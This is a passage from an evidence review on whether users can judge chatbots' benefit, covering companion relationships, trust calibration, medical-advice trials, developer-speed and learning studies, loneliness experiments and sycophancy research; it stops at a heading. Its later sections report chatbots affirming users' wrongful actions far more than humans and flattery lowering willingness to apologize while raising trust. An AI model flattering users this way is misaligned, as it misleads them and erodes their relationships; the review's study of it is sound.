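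A user who thinks a chatbot cares about her will take its warmth as concern. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave people the same conversational AI but told them either that its motives were caring, that they were manipulative, or that it had none. People who perceived a caring motive found the AI more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better. Not everyone believes what an experimenter tells them, so some of these people may have been inclined to like the AI anyway. Still, believing that a chatbot cares could plausibly make a user think it helps her more, even if the chatbot is unchanged. The belief could also increase the actual benefit, if feeling cared for is comforting.

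Believing that a chatbot cares could also make harm harder to notice. A friend who cared about a user would probably say something if she stopped going out. If she thinks the chatbot cares in the same way, she may take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Some users also come to feel that the chatbot needs them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* cites research on Replika in which emotional dependence often involved seeing the chatbot as having needs and emotions that the user had to look after. These users might keep talking to the chatbot out of guilt while believing they do it out of love.

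Comfort can in turn support the belief. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that people who want companionship may keep believing that a chatbot is conscious despite strong evidence against it, but only as long as they can justify the belief to themselves.

### Neutrality, training and money

Many people think chatbots are impartial. Several of the LGBTQ+ respondents in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of why people do or don't ask chatbots for health and relationship advice, saw them as inherently unbiased. Others suspected that the supposedly neutral answers suited a default user unlike themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study in which people thought self-interest and bad intentions played a smaller part in algorithms' decisions than in humans'. Participants in one experiment praised flattering chatbots for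 being objective.

A user who thinks the chatbot is neutral will treat its agreement as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she asks whether she was right to end a friendship and starts out 50% sure that she was. If she assumes the chatbot agrees with people 80% of the time when they are right and 30% when they are wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. But if it really agrees 95% of the time when people are right and 85% when they are wrong, her confidence should rise only to 53%. After three such answers, treated as independent, she would be 95% sure when she should be 58% sure. She may then count the conversations as a benefit of the chatbot, because she believes they helped her see the situation clearly.

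The same belief can do some good. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research suggesting that people are less resistant to opposing views from a chatbot, because they see it as less biased and less intent on persuading them. Preliminary evidence suggests that this can reduce hostility towards people on the other side.

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A user who knows this has a reason to discount a chatbot's praise, since earlier users may have rewarded praise whether or not they deserved it. There seems to be little research on how many users know. The closest answer in the collection by Cheng and colleagues is a comparison with training a dog by showing it a trick and rewarding it for doing well. Animal metaphors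 of all kinds made up 2% of the answers, but a person could know about the rewards without using an animal metaphor.

Evidence on what users think companies want is also thin. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025), participants drew how their data moved when they used Bard (Google's chatbot, now called Gemini) and ChatGPT with travel services. All those who tested ChatGPT saw it as an agent that passes data to another company and returns with the results. The drawings show where people think their data goes, but not whether they think anyone profits from longer conversations. Users who never consider that possibility have one less reason to question why the chatbot is so pleasant.

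*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who were dependent on AI with others who were not. Asked whether organizations use chatbots unethically, the dependent participants typically answered 3 out of 5 and the rest answered 4, but the relationship with dependence was not statistically significant. Both groups typically gave 4 out of 5 to the statement that chatbots can have a positive impact on well-being, and the lowest possible answer when asked whether chatbots had damaged their relationships. The dependent participants may have been right about their relationships, but they would have given the same answer if they had failed to notice damage.

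### Thirty people in love with a chatbot

For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people between November 2024 and May 2025 who were in romantic or intimate relationships with AI. They recruited participants through a Chinese-language community on the social media platform rednote. Most were women under 35, and ten also had a human partner. Their AI relationships had lasted between 1 and 58 months.

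Most of these users denied that AI has a will of its own, yet all said they felt loved. One knew that her partner was a server somewhere and still felt butterflies when he asked about her day. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found the same pattern more widely, with people attributing beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have none. Asking users what a chatbot is may therefore reveal little about how they respond to it.

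Memory mattered a lot to the people Pang and colleagues interviewed. When a chatbot brought up films that one man liked, he felt that it really existed and had thought about him. A language model can only work from the text it is given, so apps create continuity by saving notes and summaries from earlier conversations. When this failed, some users made up explanations. One decided that her chatbot partner was having a bad day. Another invented amnesia after a car crash so that she wouldn't have to admit that the chatbot had lost the earlier conversation. Users who treat recall as affection and forgetting as part of the story won't see either as a reason to doubt the relationship.

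Their accounts of benefit are specific and sometimes moving. One woman had been depressed and suicidal after leaving a violent boyfriend. She first gave the chatbot his personality, then gradually reshaped it into a guide, and she credited it with making her calmer at work and more confident. The chatbot may have helped, but she began using it at one of the worst points of her life and had been talking to it for 11 months, so she would probably have recovered somewhat without it. Another participant said she got on better with her human partner once AI had relieved her stress.

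Eight participants said that relying on AI had made them less interested in friends and family. One of them was also proud that she no longer needed to rely on men or friends, and Pang and colleagues present this as empowerment. A survey that counted social contacts might record the same change as displacement. She noticed the change, but whether it was good for her depends partly on which account of well-being one accepts.

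The clearest report of harm came from a woman who said she had become more selfish and calculating. Her partner, friends and therapist had also noticed a change for the worse. The therapist, who had originally suggested chatting with AI, later advised her not to rely on it too much, but she couldn't accept this advice. She had few illusions about the chatbot. She compared it to a host hired at a bar and said it had no genuine feelings. Another participant, who believed her AI partner existed in a world they had built through language, reported becoming more secure in her attachments. The first woman's case shows that a user can be realistic about a chatbot and still change for the worse, though two cases can't show that false beliefs are healthier.

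Pang and colleagues propose that these differences arise because AI amplifies whatever emotional direction a person brings to it. The interviews can't really test this. Nobody knows how these people would have fared without AI, and it is easy to decide afterwards that someone who recovered had been heading towards recovery all along. The researchers also interviewed only people whose relationships were continuing, which leaves out anyone who had quit because theirs was going badly. Two of the researchers had tried AI intimacy themselves. They thought this helped participants speak openly, but acknowledged that their familiarity with virtual romance might make their interpretations more favourable.

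### Does a more accurate picture help?

People who understand chatbots better may also judge their benefits more accurately, but this is an assumption. No one seems to have published a study in which researchers taught a randomly chosen group how chatbots work, then compared perceived benefit with measured effects in that group and in a control group. There is more research on whether AI literacy, the ability to understand, use and evaluate AI, changes how much people rely on it.

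*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) predicts that students with higher AI literacy will use AI as much as others but check its output more. Knowledge does seem to help people make sense of a chatbot's odd behaviour. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a study in which experienced users treated nonsensical answers as errors, while novices thought the model was acting on its own and found this frightening.

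Experiments have had less success in improving people's judgment. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about AI by role-playing a language model's training scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but they did not rate their ability to recognize persuasion by AI significantly higher (5.53 against 5.42). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment with three interventions meant to improve how people rely on language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to help people rely on the right answers.

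Chen and colleagues tried to change people's mental models of chatbots. Participants watched either no video or a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video rated the models' cognitive and emotional capacities higher. In the second study, participants also answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system that was wrong half the time. They gave the same answer as the AI 75% of the time after the machine video and 77% after the companion video, which was not a reliable difference overall. The machine video did make them more cautious about self-contradictory answers, but half of those answers were right, so this caution alone wouldn't have made them more accurate.

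Believing that a chatbot is conscious may not make people more likely to take its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people could revise their decisions after seeing a language model's advice. People who attributed more intelligence to the model followed its advice more, while those who attributed more capacity for experience, such as emotions, followed it less. People's attachment to a chatbot could still depend on whether they believe it has feelings, but an advice task would not measure that.

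Even an engineer who trains chatbots can't say how lonely she would have been without one. Her knowledge gives her reasons to discount some signs that a chatbot is good for her, such as its praise or apparent concern, but she could discount them too much. If talking to a chatbot calms her down, the calm is real even though she knows she is talking to a program.

A little knowledge may also make people more confident in what they already think. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, people who watched any of the videos rated chatbots' mental capacities about the same, on average, as people who watched none, but they were more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47).

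## Tests with a known answer: trust, speed and learning

Researchers can check a chatbot's answer to a physics question against a textbook, but they can't observe how lonely a user would have been without the chatbot. An answer key lets them mark each of a user's judgments separately and work out both her bias and her discrimination. Judgments about speed and learning are harder to check because they again require a comparison with working or studying without the chatbot. Still, researchers can measure the outcome with a stopwatch or an exam and use a control group for the comparison.

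### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from older research on automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call trust calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when it is failing, and people who trust it too little ignore it when it would help. They also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. For example, a user in a hurry may rely on an answer she only half trusts.

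A user's reliance on a chatbot is appropriate if she accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. She has to do both, because she could do either one alone by accepting or rejecting all of its advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she asks a chatbot 100 questions and rates how likely each answer is to be right.

| Her confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
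| 60% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 points |
| 90% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 points |

Researchers often summarize such ratings with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

N is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m, confₘ is the average confidence in that group, and accₘ is the share of its answers that are right. Here the error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.16. The error reflects only the size of each gap, so it doesn't show that this user is overconfident in both groups.

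If she acts on the answers she is 90% sure of and looks up the rest, she acts on 42 of the 62 right answers (68%) and looks up 20 of the 38 wrong ones (53%). For a right answer and a wrong answer drawn at random, there is a 60% chance that she rated the right one higher, counting ties as half. This probability, called the area under the curve (AUC), measures discrimination. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

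Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If she had rated every answer 62% likely to be right, her calibration error would be zero, because 62 of the 100 are right. But her ratings wouldn't help her decide which answers to check.

### What a model "knows" and what people think it knows

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. When it chooses between options A, B, C and D, the probability it gives to its chosen letter is a fairly good guide to whether the choice is right. Users normally see an explanation instead of this number, and the explanation usually sounds confident.

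Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users miss. They tested GPT-3.5 (released in 2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) on 350 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects from high-school physics to professional exams, and GPT-4o mini (2024) on 336 trivia questions. They measured GPT-4o mini's confidence in a trivia answer by asking it whether the answer was true or false and taking the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's ordinary explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment with different explanations.

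| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| | Discrimination (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| | Discrimination (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
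| | Discrimination (AUC) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the user in the invented example. Assuming their confidence followed bell curves, their d′ was between 0.3 and 0.4, compared with about 1 for the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, most of their calibration error came from overconfidence. People who thought they knew a subject did not judge the answers noticeably better. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.289 among people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% and 0.292 among the rest. Self-rated knowledge had no effect for PaLM 2 either.

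The choice of questions probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers included more hard questions than usual to cover the whole range of model confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. Someone who had learned from everyday use that chatbots are usually right about trivia would therefore look overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 51% of the full set of exam questions right and 50% of the selected ones. It also doesn't explain the poor discrimination, since AUC doesn't depend on the overall share of right answers.

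In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the barest). Flattery can also raise trust without making an answer more accurate.

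People were least confident after "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that words its uncertainty accurately, by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data, which slightly exaggerates the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5's users still had an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations.

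However, honest wording did not help people choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps someone who can look it up or ask somebody else.

Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which reduces overconfidence even if users learn nothing. A user who is always 90% sure has a calibration error of 0.35 with a model that is right 55% of the time, and 0 with one that is right 90% of the time. Her AUC is 0.5 in both cases. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot.

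### Medical answers and the people who use them

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used doctors' judgments as the answer key. The researchers had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions that patients had posted to HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were also about as willing to follow low-accuracy AI advice (3.85 out of 5) as doctors' advice (3.68).

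By the standard of appropriate reliance, these people did well at accepting good AI answers and badly at rejecting poor ones. But some AI answers may have been better than their label in the answer key. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe". Physicians who knew which answers came from AI also rated those answers lower than doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know found no significant difference.

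Participants found the AI answers, accurate or not, easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and readers may mistake clarity for correctness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) covers more recent systems. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete, but trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate. Only ten laypeople and five physicians took part, so these patterns may not hold up.

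Rating somebody else's answer is also different from getting help with a symptom. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the second task with 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024. Each participant read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

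When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group did so 47% of the time, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* All groups of participants chose the right course of action in roughly 43% of cases.

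In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. Two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

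Participants were more confident when they had chosen the right course of action, so they had some idea of how they were doing. But their overall opinion of chatbots was a poor guide to whether chatbots had helped. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been worse at naming conditions and no better at deciding what to do. Users of Llama 3 and Command R+ did not differ significantly from the control group in how likely they were to recommend them. The GPT-4o users may have valued the speed or the clear explanations, and nobody had told them the right answers before they gave their opinion.

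Most people who use chatbots for health are satisfied too. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% of whom used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. Only 12% chose "extremely helpful", according to Pew Research Center's detailed figures, so much of this satisfaction is moderate.

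The survey and the trial don't contradict each other. A fifth of US adults use chatbots to help understand lab results and 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and the trial tested neither use. People who found chatbots unhelpful may also have stopped using them. But 25% of adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which are close to the tasks in the trial. A user who decides to stay at home and recovers will probably think the advice was good, though many minor illnesses clear up regardless of the advice.

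The chatbots people used in 2026 were also better than those in the 2024 trial. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at the hospital group Mass General Brigham in which the most recent models outperformed older ones, even with web search and reasoning turned off. But more medical knowledge might not help laypeople much, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario.

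Better questions from the chatbot might help more. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that standard tests give models a tidy case history that a real patient has not yet put together. In a 1975 study it cites, doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. If newer chatbots take a good history, the users in Pew's survey may be more accurate than the 2024 trial suggests.

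### Feeling faster

Programmers can time their work, so researchers can check whether AI tools speed them up as much as they think. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. According to *IACDM* (2026), a proposal for organizing AI-assisted programming, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, mainly using the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They worked on software projects they had known for an average of five years.

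Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. If a task would have taken an hour without AI, they thought it took 48 minutes with AI, when it took about 71. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning researchers 38%.

These developers had an advantage over most chatbot users because they regularly worked without AI and could compare. But each completed only about 15 tasks, roughly half with AI and half without, and programming tasks vary a lot in length. With eight tasks of each kind, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.4 standard deviations of her task times. No one could be expected to notice a 19% slowdown reliably from so few tasks.

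Too little data doesn't explain why the developers' average guess was so far off in AI's favour. It would have led to scattered guesses, with some developers thinking AI had slowed them down and others thinking it had sped them up. Their estimates had barely moved from their predictions, which suggests that they relied on what they already believed. They may also have judged time by effort, so the work felt faster because it was easier.

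The slowdown itself is probably out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes an experiment that METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers who had also taken part in the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR warns that the true gains could be much larger among the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Developers who find AI very useful have good reason to avoid a study that makes them work without it. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, although METR's data are very weak evidence of how much more.

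A developer who has said since early 2025 that AI makes her faster may therefore have been wrong at first and right later, without becoming better at judging. Each time a company changes a chatbot's model, the same could happen to someone who believes the chatbot is good for her.

People still report gains that are hard to believe. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2. Working three times as fast would cut task time by 67%, far more than either estimate from the experiment, though the survey covered different people, kinds of work and tools. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup, and METR suggests that they had its earlier findings in mind. If so, knowing about a bias may make people more cautious, but it is unclear whether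 it made the staff more accurate.

Developers could also be right about their own speed and still miss the problems they create for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites records of 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. These records have no control group, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused. A developer who finishes early may not see the extra hour a colleague spends checking her code, just as a companion chatbot's user may not see how her friends feel about her absence.

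### Learning less without noticing

Students often judge how much they have learned by how well practice went, and a chatbot can make practice go very well. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. Others used a version with instructions from teachers, which gave hints instead of full answers. The control group had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

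Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam. Those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. Students with the ordinary chatbot rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the control group rated its own. Those with the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam, though they hadn't.

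Each student judged only her own learning and exam performance, and the researchers compared the groups, so no student had to imagine how she would have done without the chatbot. The students therefore misjudged their present state, and they would have carried that error into any judgment of the chatbot's effect on them. GPT-4 also made many mistakes on these problems in 2023. A newer model would make fewer, but it would also give students more correct solutions to copy, so they would not necessarily learn more.

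Adults may notice more. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic had 52 mostly junior software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, either with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a statistically significant difference. They scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, a gap of about 0.7 SD. Some of those who had used AI noticed the loss, saying they felt lazy or had gaps in their understanding.

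How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who asked it conceptual questions or requested explanations did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these ways of working at random, so developers who ask for explanations may learn more under any conditions. A user who wants to know whether AI is harming her skills could still learn a lot by trying a similar task without the chatbot.

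People also overestimate how well they do with AI's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people use the 2024 version of ChatGPT to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the admission test for American law schools. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population that had taken the test without AI, so they would have been right to say that ChatGPT helped, but they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. With a newer model that solved nearly all the problems, users would have little room to overestimate their scores, even if their judgment had not improved.

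### From answers to well-being

Someone who is bad at spotting wrong answers could still be good at judging whether a chatbot improves her life. Most participants in the quiz experiments knew little about the subjects, whereas a user knows a great deal about her own moods and friendships. She can tell that she feels calmer after a conversation without the kind of knowledge she would need to spot a wrong answer about physics.

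A user who checks a chatbot's answers can gradually learn when to trust it, as people did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues once they saw the correct answers. But this skill may not help her judge whether a year of evening conversations has made her lonelier.

The studies of speed and learning are more relevant to well-being because they concern what AI does to the person using it. They show that a pleasant or easy experience can lead people to overrate the results. But they mostly measure average errors, and provide little evidence on whether users' own reports can distinguish the people AI helps from those it harms. People might also make the opposite error about companionship. Developers expected AI to speed them up, while someone who is embarrassed about confiding in a chatbot may expect it to be bad for her and overlook some of the good it does.

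## Experiments on comfort, flattery and persuasion

### More relief than people expected

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people about technologies for coping with loneliness, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. People who have never used one have to guess whether it would help them, and those who underestimate the benefit may never try one and find out.

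In April 2023 the researchers tested such guesses by having people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to the chatbot believing it was a person. The chatbot, a cheerful character called Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3. Everyone answered the three-question loneliness scale before and after. They also predicted whether they would feel more or less lonely and connected, and afterwards reported whether they did.

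| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Predicted feeling | Reported feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Chatbot, believed human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

Lower numbers are better throughout, and 50 in the last two columns would mean no change. People who knew they were talking to a chatbot felt 9 points better than they had predicted, the reverse of the impact bias. YouTube viewers also felt better than they had predicted, by 8 points, so the error may have little to do with chatbots.

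The chatbot eased loneliness about as much as a person did (6.8 points against 7.1), but the person was a stranger chatting by text who was also paid to take part. The groups were small, and judging from the reported test statistics, the true difference between the chatbot and the stranger could be 6 or 7 points in either direction, about as large as the relief itself. The evidence that the chatbot helped more than doing nothing is much stronger, but its advantage over YouTube could be due to chance.

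The researchers had recruited 601 people. They dropped about half for failing a comprehension check, mostly because of one confusing question, and others for seeing through the deception about Jessie. Keeping the people who failed the confusing question didn't change the main results.

The feelings reported in the last column show perceived benefit. YouTube viewers reported nearly as much benefit as chatbot users, although their measured loneliness fell less than half as much. With so few people, this mismatch could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat perceived benefit and the measured drop in loneliness as equivalent.

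A year later the researchers ran a one-week experiment with 1,072 people, of whom 922 finished. One group talked for 15 minutes a day to a GPT-4 chatbot that kept notes on earlier conversations. Another only reported its loneliness, and a third only predicted how such a week would go. Sessions lowered loneliness by an average of 5.9 points, compared with a predicted 4.4. The evidence for this underestimate is weaker than for the first one, because the difference was not statistically significant on any single day, only in a test that treated each person's seven answers as if they came from seven people. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had raised people's expectations by then.

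The relief did not build up over the week either. The gap in loneliness between the control group and the chatbot group after its sessions stayed about the same, and the version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026 describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". A user who says she feels less lonely after a conversation is therefore probably right, but this evidence does not show that the conversations are making her less lonely in general.

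Asking people about loneliness beforehand might have prompted them to report an improvement. In another experiment, with 713 people, the researchers asked only afterwards. People who had talked to the companion scored 11 points lower on loneliness than people whose chatbot could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar.

The comfort seems to come mostly from feeling heard. In an experiment with 1,381 people, a companion chatbot lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant that offered help without emotion lowered it by 2.1. People gave the companion 71 out of 100 for how well it had heard them, and gave the assistant 25.

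### Being told that you are right

Chatbots seem to criticize a user's behavior less often than people do, though a good listener can do so and still make someone feel heard. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on three sets of prompts and counted how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

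| Prompts | Number | Humans affirmed | Models affirmed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

Models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, because the detailed results use the human rate of 39% as the baseline. In one of the Reddit posts, someone who found no bins in a park had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. A human reader replied that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

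The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% because the researchers picked posts that people had condemned. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up most of a typical model's replies to requests for advice. When the models did take a side, they usually took the user's. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all to test how such replies affect readers. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either defended or criticized them. In the third, they recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattery than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

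| Experiment | People | Felt "in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more, and in the live conversations they were 13% more willing to return to it.

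Part of the explanation may be that the flattering chatbot rarely mentioned the other person's point of view. Someone who never hears the other side has less reason to apologize. In an analysis of the live conversations, included in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the flattering chatbot brought up the other person's view in fewer than 10% of its messages, while the critical one did so much more often. The researchers did not vary this separately, so it remains only a plausible mechanism.

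Warmth doesn't explain the effect, since a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A chatbot could therefore in principle keep the manner that comforts lonely people and still disagree with them. People trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much.

Flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. In written comments on the live conversations and imagined disputes, 7% of people who received flattery and 8% of those who received criticism called the AI objective, so on this rough measure, participants could not tell an adviser that always took their side from one that never did.

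It is less clear how much of the harm came from flattery. The experiments had no group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so the differences could come partly from criticism making people feel worse about themselves. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live conversations, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. They had also asked for ambiguous disputes, so some participants were presumably in the right and were misled by the critical chatbot.

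Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng argued that popular online comments and expert answers may be a poor stand-in for real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng also warned that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic and be harder to use. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), the researchers replied that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. They had compared it with outsiders with no stake in the dispute because people often treat a chatbot as a neutral outside opinion. Answers from paid online workers gave similar results, but the researchers agreed that people close to the user might respond differently.

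The chatbot's flattery may change little if the user would otherwise have complained to a friend who always takes her side, but it could keep her from making an apology she owes if she would otherwise have asked her sister, who tells her when she is being unfair.

Nobody checked whether the participants went on to apologize. People may reconsider after feeling vindicated by a conversation, or never make the apology they intended. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* also points out that the conversations were brief. To learn how flattering advice affects people's relationships, researchers have to give it to them for weeks.

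### Who seems biased

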